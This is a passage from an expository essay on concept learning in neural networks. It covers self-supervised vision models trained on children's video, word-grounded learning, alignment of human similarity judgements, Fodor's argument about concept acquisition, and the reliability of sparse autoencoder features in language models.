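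Success shows that the information about a category is present in a form that a weighted sum can use. It doesn't show that the network divides pictures into those categories. Garrabrant's printed symbols make the difference clear. Let x be 1 for blue and 0 for green, and let y be the printed number. With these two coordinates and a threshold, a weighted sum can pick out 14 of the 16 possible predicates. The exceptions are grue and bleen, whose members lie at opposite corners of a square. If the network also supplies the product xy as a third coordinate, the sum

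1 − x − y + 2xy

equals 1 for every grue symbol and 0 for every bleen one, and a read-out can now learn all 16 predicates. A good score for "blue" would then be no evidence that the network prefers blue to grue. Vision transformers supply hundreds of coordinates, so there are a great many categories that a read-out could find in them.

Two checks make the results more informative than this example suggests. The researchers test the read-out on new pictures, so it can't succeed just by memorising the old ones. They also give an untrained network the same labels, and its low score shows that the read-out alone can't explain the trained network's higher score. Training on unlabelled video has made people's categories much easier to find, but the researchers still need labels to pick them out from the alternatives. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), Orhan, Gupta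 and Lake took a similar view of an earlier experiment, writing that the representations did not strictly correspond to abstract categories but were abstract enough to support categorisation.

Some of the evidence relies less on labels. Orhan and Lake averaged the descriptions of the pictures in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and mapped the averages. Dogs, birds, vehicles and musical instruments tended to form separate groups. The labels determined which pictures to average, but not which classes ended up together. Averaging could still hide a lot of overlap between individual pictures.

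Finding the pictures most similar to a given one doesn't require labels. For a picture of an elephant, the network trained on child S's video retrieved dogs, primates and other mammals. For a thatched roof, it retrieved rolls of hay, which have a similar texture. An untrained network mostly retrieved pictures with similar overall colours, as did a direct comparison of pixels. Training therefore moves the network from matching by colour towards matching by shape, texture and kind.

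### Finding objects without a labelled test

In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) replaced the read-out with a question about movement. They point out that earlier self-supervised methods perform much worse on children's video than on selected photographs, and that each new task needs its own labelled read-out. They trained a network on 868 hours of video from 34 children. The network received one frame and a random 10% of the patches from another frame, less than half a second away, and had to predict the rest of the second frame. Because the first frame shows what everything looks like, the network can use the few patches from the second to infer how things have moved.

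To find an object, Aw and colleagues take a picture, specify that one small patch has moved, and have the network predict the next frame. If the patch is on a cup, the network predicts that the rest of the cup moves too, while the table stays where it is. They count the pixels that move in the prediction as the object. On a test of finding objects this way, the network did about as well as several systems trained on large numbers of human-drawn outlines, though slightly worse than SAM2, the best of them. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child performed similarly on most of the tasks.

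This is better evidence than a linear read-out that unlabelled data can supply a concept, here the concept of a separate physical object. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, the motion of a rigid object is nearly redundant, because almost any patch of it shows how the whole is moving. But the researchers chose which question to ask because they already knew that the parts of an object move together. The method also finds individual objects, not kinds of object. It can separate a dog from the carpet, but the tests don't show whether the network would group that dog with other dogs.

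### Adding the words a child hears

Children also hear people talk about what they see. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 61 hours of video from child S and the words spoken around the child. The data contained 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances, and covered about 1% of the child's waking hours between the ages of 6 and 25 months.

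One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more similar if the frame and utterance had occurred at the same time, and less similar if they hadn't. To test the model, the researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and four pictures, and it chose the picture whose list was most similar to the word's. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The next table gives the results for 22 concepts from the child's surroundings.

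| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| frames paired with the words spoken at the time | 61.6% |
| same frames and words, paired at random | 26.7% |
| vision network left untrained | 38.0% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web pictures | 66.7% |
| linear read-out trained on thousands of labelled frames | 81.6% |

Speech provides labels, but they are unreliable because a parent may say "ball" while looking for one that isn't in view. Vong and colleagues estimate that one direct label is worth at least seven examples from ordinary speech. The model did much worse on pictures of single objects on a white background, choosing correctly in only 34.7% of trials, although it did better than chance on most of the 64 concepts tested.

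The main model's vision network was first trained on the child's video without words. A version without this earlier training still reached 58.3%, so words can also guide much of the visual learning, and it is hard to say how much of the main model's result depends on categories the network had already found. Words and visual patterns also don't always correspond one to one. The pictures closest to "stairs" formed two groups, indoor and outdoor. A learner without words might have kept these as two concepts, which the shared word joins.

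### How closely the categories match people's

A network can pass a test of category names and still represent the wrong things as similar. Psychologists often study similarity by asking people which of three pictures is the odd one out. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected such judgements from 473 people for *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. Some sets contained three quite different things, some three members of one category, and some two members of one category and one of another. The researchers then compared people's majority choices with those of several vision networks, before and after correcting the networks with human data. Guessing would match the majority choice 33% of the time.

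| Pictures compared | Before correction | After correction | One person against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| from broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| from within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The networks already separated categories well, but they captured little of how categories relate to one another. One network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Training with labels did not fix this, since a network can learn to tell a lizard from a fern without placing the lizard nearer to a dog. On broad comparisons, a network trained to name categories scored lowest, at 36%, and DINOv2, a self-supervised network, scored highest, at 57%.

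The correction began with an existing vision network, whose description x of a picture Muttenthaler and colleagues replaced by

x′ = Wx + b.

They chose the weights W and constants b so that the new similarities predicted people's odd-one-out choices for pictures of 1,854 objects. The corrected network then picked the odd one out in many new sets of three, and the other networks trained on its choices.

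The formula can stretch some directions and shrink others. Suppose a network describes a lizard as (5,1), a fern as (5,0) and a dog as (1,1), where the first number represents texture and the second represents being an animal. The lizard is 1 away from the fern and 4 away from the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. If W multiplies the second number by five, the lizard is 5 away from the fern and still 4 away from the dog, so the fern becomes the odd one out. The corrected network made the same choice as people in 61.7% of cases on the original test, where the estimated maximum was 66.7%. The network therefore already contained much of the information people use to judge similarity, and human judgements supplied the weights.

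Applying these weights also improved the networks' accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons when they had to recognise new categories from a single labelled picture of each. A system that had to learn from few examples might therefore arrive at similar weights on its own, though in this study people provided them.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, made a similar comparison for more than 40 language models. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic experiments, including Eleanor Rosch's, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. They used k-means to group each model's internal representations of words such as "robin" and "chair". On a scale where 0 means chance agreement with the human categories and 1 means a perfect match, the models typically scored about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an old and comparatively small model,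 scored 0.60. The models learned from text in which people had already used the category names, so they did not learn the categories from raw experience.

The models did less well at ranking items within a category by how typical they are, as people do when they rate robins as more typical birds than penguins. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each model's representation of an item was to its representation of the category's name, then compared the resulting ranking with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. Those figures come from each model's first layer, which represents words without context, and the researchers didn't ask the models for ratings. The models may contain more information about typicality than this measure detects.

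Shani and colleagues also scored each way of grouping the items. Like the colour-naming formula, the score balances simplicity against keeping similar items together:

I(X;C) + average squared distance from the group's centre,

where X is the item and C is its group. A lower score is better. The groups from k-means scored better than the human categories for every model, and Shani and colleagues conclude that language models favour compression while people keep distinctions that are useful for flexible reasoning.

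However, the comparison favours the models. The researchers measured these squared distances in each model's own space, and k-means minimises exactly those distances, so human categories were very unlikely to score better. By contrast, Zaslavsky and colleagues found that colour names are close to optimal in a space based on human vision. Whether human categories look wasteful may depend mostly on whether distances are measured in a model's space or in one based on human perception.

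### Things to save from a fire

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou described categories that people make up for a purpose, such as things to save from a fire. A cat, a passport and a box of old letters belong to this category, but they look nothing alike and rarely appear together in photographs, so no cluster of pictures corresponds to it.

Such categories also rule out a single fixed table of similarities. People asked to choose the odd one out from a pet cat, a wild lynx and a passport usually choose the passport. When deciding what to save from a house fire, they would choose the lynx. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't account for context. A learner could use different weights for each purpose, with a large weight on "hard to replace" during a fire, but photographs alone don't reveal people's purposes.

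This is a serious problem for the view that every concept is a pattern already present in the data, and a smaller one for the view that data supply the features from which concepts are built. The relevant features have observable consequences, so a learner that watched people for long enough could find out which things they can carry, which they look for after losing them and which they buy again without regret. It could then combine these features when needed. Davis's position fits this case well, since the purpose determines what to predict, and the facts then determine what belongs in the category.

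### Fodor's argument that nobody learns new concepts

If people build the fire category from concepts they already have, its novelty is limited. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that all concept learning is limited in this way. Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, set out an argument from his work that runs roughly as follows:

1. All learning consists in confirming hypotheses, so to learn a concept is to confirm a hypothesis about its meaning.
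2. A learner can confirm a hypothesis only if it can already represent it.
3. It can represent a hypothesis about a concept's meaning only if it can define the concept in terms of concepts it already has.
4. A learner therefore can't learn any concept that it couldn't already define.

Fodor also thought that most simple words, such as "doorknob", have no definition. It follows that nobody learns the concept of a doorknob. The concept must be innate, or people must acquire it by some process other than learning.

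One reply starts from Quine's innate sense of similarity. A child who hears "yellow" needs only a disposition to treat yellow things as alike, not a definition, and can then find the boundary from examples. Clatterbuck and Gentry think this explains too little. If the innate similarity space never changes and concepts must be simple regions of it, such as convex ones, the child can learn only concepts that match neat perceptual similarities, and would go on grouping whales with fish.

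They propose that learning can change the space itself, and they take their examples from data analysis. Suppose a learner records the height and weight of many people and giraffes. The two measurements rise together, so principal component analysis can replace them with one new dimension, which Clatterbuck and Gentry call "bulk". If both are in standard units, bulk is

(height + weight)/√2.

The calculation produces bulk without anyone having to propose it as a hypothesis first. A learner that then keeps only bulk can no longer distinguish a tall, light animal from a short, heavy one, so it will group animals differently.

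Isomap, another method, can make larger changes. If the data lie on a sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll, two points on neighbouring layers are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. Isomap measures distance along the sheet through chains of near neighbours, much as Carnap connected colours by chains of small resemblances. It then lays the sheet flat, so a convex region of the original space may not be convex in the new one. Clatterbuck and Gentry call two systems of concepts incommensurate when the natural groupings of one are not natural groupings of the other.

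Fodor could answer that bulk is not new by his standard, because the formula defines it in terms of height and weight. The same is true of any feature that a network computes from pixels, since the computation amounts to a definition. This is correct, but his conclusion then has little force. One of Orhan and Lake's transformers has 85 million adjustable numbers, so its "definition" of a dog would be a formula with millions of terms. A newborn whose brain could in principle come to compute such a formula does not already have the concept of a dog in any useful sense. The argument still shows that a learner can acquire only the concepts its methods can produce or, in other words, that it needs an inductive bias.

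Clatterbuck and Gentry don't claim that unlabelled data are enough. The difference between two categories may not lie along the directions of greatest variation, which are the ones principal component analysis finds. With labels, a learner can choose the direction that best separates the named groups, or add a dimension that separates them, such as one for being a mammal. The product xy, which made grue available to a linear read-out, is one such added dimension. Adding dimensions is powerful enough to explain how people learn strange new concepts, but for the same reason it can't explain why they learned "green" instead of "grue".

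Some evidence suggests that labels help people in this way. In a 2007 experiment by Gary Lupyan and colleagues, adults learned to approach one kind of drawn alien and flee from another, slightly different kind. People who also heard a nonsense name for each kind learned faster and made fewer mistakes. Clatterbuck and Gentry also cite studies of people who had lost language through brain damage, or who sorted things while doing a verbal task. These people had trouble with categories that depend on a single feature, such as being green, but less trouble with categories whose members are alike in many ways. So without words, "green" may be harder to pick out than "dog", even though it is much simpler to describe.

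## Searching for concepts inside a trained network

A linear read-out can find the concept "dog" in a network only after someone has supplied labelled examples of dogs. A researcher who wants to know which concepts a network uses, without guessing them first, might instead look at its neurons one at a time and collect the texts or pictures that make each one highly active. This often works badly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

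One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can represent more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own direction in the space of possible activity. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents dogs by the direction (1, 0), contracts by (0, 1) and blue by (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron is then active for dogs and blue things, and the second for contracts and blue things. An activity of (0.71, 0.71) could mean blue, or a dog and a contract at lower strength. But if each appears independently in one text in a hundred, a dog and a contract appear together in only one in ten thousand, so blue is the better guess.

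### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, which Kirchner used to test condensation, tries to recover such directions without labels. A researcher runs a language model on a large amount of text and records its activity x at one layer for each word or piece of a word. An encoder turns x into a long list of strengths f, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

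The W's and b's are adjustable numbers, and σ replaces negative or small values with zero. Each strength in f belongs to one direction, a column of W_dec, and the two together make up a feature. In GPT-2 small, x has 768 numbers, while f might have 16,384, nearly all of them zero for any one word. Training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) grows as more features become active, and λ sets its weight. In the original design, called ReLU after the function it uses for σ, S is the sum of the strengths. Every direction must have length 1, because otherwise the program could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

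With the three directions above, the decoder can rebuild (0.71, 0.71) exactly in two ways. Blue at strength 1 gives S = 1, while a dog and a contract together, each at strength 0.71, give S = 1.42. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.10 and 0.14, so training favours blue. A later design, TopK, has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each word.

In 2023 a team at Anthropic led by Trenton Bricken applied the method to a small language model, and in 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues applied it to the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The features found in language models included one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for Hebrew script, according to *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025). Bricken's team conjectured that a large enough list of features, called a dictionary, might contain the network's "true features".

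### Blue squares, or blue and square

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes, where every input has one of each. An autoencoder could learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two at a time. It could also learn nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", and use one at a time. Sparsity favours the nine combinations, which is unwelcome because they don't represent colour and shape separately.

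Suppose the six directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1. A blue square then has an activity of length √2. The six-feature dictionary describes it with two strengths that add up to 2, and the nine-feature dictionary with a single strength of about 1.41. Both rebuild every input exactly, so training favours the nine combinations, which have the lower sparsity penalty, even if colour and shape are independent. Garrabrant's method would instead use that independence to separate colour from shape. An autoencoder with only six features can't give each of the nine combinations its own feature, so whether it finds blue or blue squares depends on how many features the researcher chose.

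Real dictionaries also change as they grow. Bricken's team found a feature for base64, a code that writes computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded text. To test whether larger dictionaries only make finer distinctions, Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger ones into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had lacked some information. For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for "make sure" with no close counterpart in the 768-feature one. Other features repeated information that the smaller dictionary already had, and some of these resembled several of its features, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

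The researchers then trained a second autoencoder, with only 2,304 features, on the 49,152 directions of the first. It used about four features to represent each direction. It broke the direction for "Einstein" down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right direction from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

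This is good evidence that the features of a large dictionary can be broken into parts. It is weaker evidence that they are the wrong features, since people have a concept of Einstein as well as concepts of scientists and Germany. The parts also accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions.

### Different starting points

If the data and the method together determined the features, two autoencoders of the same size and design would find the same ones. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement between seeds.

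They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same text in the same order. A program then paired the features one to one to make the paired directions as similar as possible, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and the cosine of the angle between the partners was at least 0.7 in both (an angle of about 45 degrees or less). A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in a space with 768 axes, where even the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15.

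The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. ReLU autoencoders shared more features than TopK ones, which may partly explain the earlier result.

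Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a smaller dictionary. The next table shows how their results varied with the design.

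| Design | Features active per word | Variation reproduced | Features found in at least 95% of other runs | Features found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. The most repeatable design was also the least accurate, so a researcher can't simply choose the best autoencoder and read off its features. More training helped, but about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after ten billion words and word pieces. The number of features allowed per word, k, can matter even more. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when k was 64, about 56% when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256.

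### Several descriptions of one circle

Two runs could produce different but equally good dictionaries. Suppose a network represents hues as points on a circle, as language models seem to do with the days of the week. One autoencoder could learn directions for red, green and blue, and describe yellow as a mixture of red and green. Another could learn yellow, cyan and magenta, and describe red as a mixture of yellow and magenta. If all hues are equally common, the two dictionaries have the same reconstruction error and average penalty. Each direction in one is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the other, a cosine of 0.5, so by Paulo and Belrose's rule the dictionaries would have no directions in common.

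Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known directions. Eighty were spread across a 32-dimensional space, and twenty lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the eighty in nearly every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the region they occupied matched closely between runs. The researchers caution that this explanation may not account for every unstable feature.

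Recovering hue might therefore not require finding a feature for each colour. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes two ways an autoencoder could capture the circle of hues. An autoencoder that represents concepts as directions can do so with a group of directions that spans the plane containing the circle, while one that represents concepts as points can place landmark points around the circle. In both cases, the features need to match the concept only as a group.

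Even if two runs find the same directions, they may describe the same activity differently. With the directions for dogs, contracts and blue, and k = 2, the activity (2, 1) could be a dog at strength 2 and a contract at strength 1, or a dog at strength 1 and blue at strength 1.41. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that this problem can arise in general, and give conditions under which both the directions and the strengths must be nearly the same in every run. The reconstruction must be accurate, features that occur together must be distinct enough, and the data must be varied. In particular, no two features may always occur together, as they do in Carnap's companionship difficulty.

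Nelson and colleagues' most elaborate design gave nearly identical results in every run on artificial data with 4,096 random directions. On Pythia, the features that two runs of this design activated for the same word overlapped by only 38%, compared with 40% for an ordinary TopK autoencoder and 63% for a simpler variant that allows negative strengths. They attribute the differences between runs to the training procedure, which may fail to find the best solution even when there is only one.

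### What each design can find

The choice of σ also limits which concepts a single feature can pick out. A ReLU feature turns on when a weighted sum passes a threshold. Suppose a network represents white, pink and red things by activity of 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. No single ReLU feature along that direction can respond only to pink things. If it turns on when activity rises above 1.5, it also responds to red things, and if it turns on when activity falls below 2.5, it also responds to white ones.

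Hindupur and colleagues built artificial data to test such limits. They scored each feature by its F1, which is 1 if the feature responds to every case of a concept and to nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders had a feature with an F1 of 1 for a concept that a straight line could separate from the others, but none above 0.5 for a concept that it couldn't. TopK autoencoders failed differently. They reproduced 80% of the variation within a concept only if k was larger than the number of dimensions the concept varied along, which ranged from 6 to 126.

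Hindupur and colleagues' design, SpaDE, turns features on according to the activity's distance from a set of learned points. It had a perfect feature for each concept in the first test, and on photographs of ten kinds of object, its best features matched the kinds more closely than the other designs' best features did. But it assumes that distance separates concepts, so its features could depend on the scale of each axis, as the clusters did for the machine by the conveyor belt. The researchers don't claim it is best for all data. They compare their result to Locatello's impossibility theorem, because in both cases the learner succeeds only if its inductive bias suits the data.

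### Networks that have learned nothing

A method for finding the concepts a network has learned should find few in a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by randomizing the weights of Pythia models and training autoencoders on the models' activity. A language model then described each feature the autoencoders found, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted when the features would respond. In many settings, the scores were about as high as for the trained models.

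A random network still responds in a similar way each time it receives the same word, so a feature can track that word. Features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words in the trained models, but stayed tied to one or a few words in the random ones. The random networks' features may therefore reflect how the text was already divided into words. However, Heap and colleagues note that earlier studies did find clear differences between trained and random networks for models with one layer and for models trained on chess.

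Stability distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the descriptions could still get high scores. This is the best evidence so far that the stable features reflect something the network has learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on data whose true features they knew. Each data point combined about twenty of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and some directions appeared much more often than others. Three of the four designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the directions, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The autoencoders mainly found the most common directions, so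 an accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary is right or complete.

They also trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma 2 2B while keeping parts of the autoencoders random. In the most successful version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The next table gives the main comparison.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
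|---|---|---|
| variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| identifying a labelled concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These directions are less random than they sound. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn 37 degrees from its starting point, so one that starts perpendicular to a real concept can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variation reproduced fell to 0.58. Training the directions therefore matters, but the usual tests barely detect its effect. They present their results as a criticism of those tests, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

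### Names that come after the search

Training an autoencoder requires no concept names, but it produces only a numbered list of directions, called features. People sometimes name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. Because there are tens of thousands of features, researchers usually use a language model instead. In Korznikov's study, GPT-4o-mini generated a short description of a feature from up to fifteen such passages. It then used the description to classify 100 other passages, half of which activated the feature, as activating it or not.

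A description can score highly without fitting the feature. Suppose a feature responds to 40% of passages about dogs and to nothing else, and its description is "dogs". All fifty passages that activate it mention dogs, and hardly any of the fifty that don't activate it will, because they are chosen at random. The description therefore gets a nearly perfect score, although the feature misses most passages about dogs. The concept that people recognise comes partly from the describer, which learned the word from human text.

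Features that only one run found can also have good names. One such feature in Paulo and Belrose's work responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the first autoencoder might have concluded that the feature was one of the network's basic concepts.

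The names carry some information. In Gerasimov's study, GPT-5 could tell stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy using only their descriptions. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned parts of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

Names added after training can't have influenced the directions, so in that sense the search uses no labels. But researchers reintroduce labels when they use the names to decide which features to report, or choose a dictionary size because its features look sensible. Choosing a VAE's penalty strength by its score against the true factors uses labels in a similar way. The language model's training text already contained human categories, as in the experiments with colour words.

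Comparing autoencoder features with labelled probes, such as the linear read-outs used on vision networks, requires labels. In one common test, researchers use labelled examples of a concept such as positive sentiment to find the feature whose activity differs most between examples with and without the concept. They then check how well this feature identifies the concept in new examples. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will fit by chance. Korznikov and colleagues found that an autoencoder with random directions could score 0.70 on this test, the same as a fully trained one. An ordinary probe can use the network's whole activity and doesn't need an autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study of such probing by Kantamneni and colleagues as part of the evidence that autoencoder features generalise poorly across tasks.

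### A useful description among several

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can accept that a dictionary isn't unique. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating its features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. On this view, red, green and blue are good features for describing hues even though yellow, cyan and magenta would work as well.

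Gerasimov and colleagues provide the strongest support for this reply. Removing stable features from the reconstruction made it much less accurate and made GPT-2 worse at predicting text. Removing unstable features did little harm, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for how rarely they were active. The researchers also built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these reproduced nearly as much of the variation as ordinary dictionaries, and more of their features were stable. So the runs share a large set of features, and many of the features that differ between them have little effect individually.

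The reply is less convincing when someone wants to know how a network works. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two autoencoders reveal different mechanisms, they can't both be correct. That is too strong for the hue circle, where both dictionaries describe the same plane correctly. But the choice of dictionary still matters to a researcher who wants to change the network's behaviour, because it determines whether they can switch off a feature for green or one for yellow, and these have different effects.

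Usefulness also has to be shown separately for each task, and success on a task doesn't prove that the features are the network's own. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an autoencoder can work well without having reproducible features. Korznikov tested changing one fact without disturbing others, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French. The partly random autoencoder did as well as the fully trained one.
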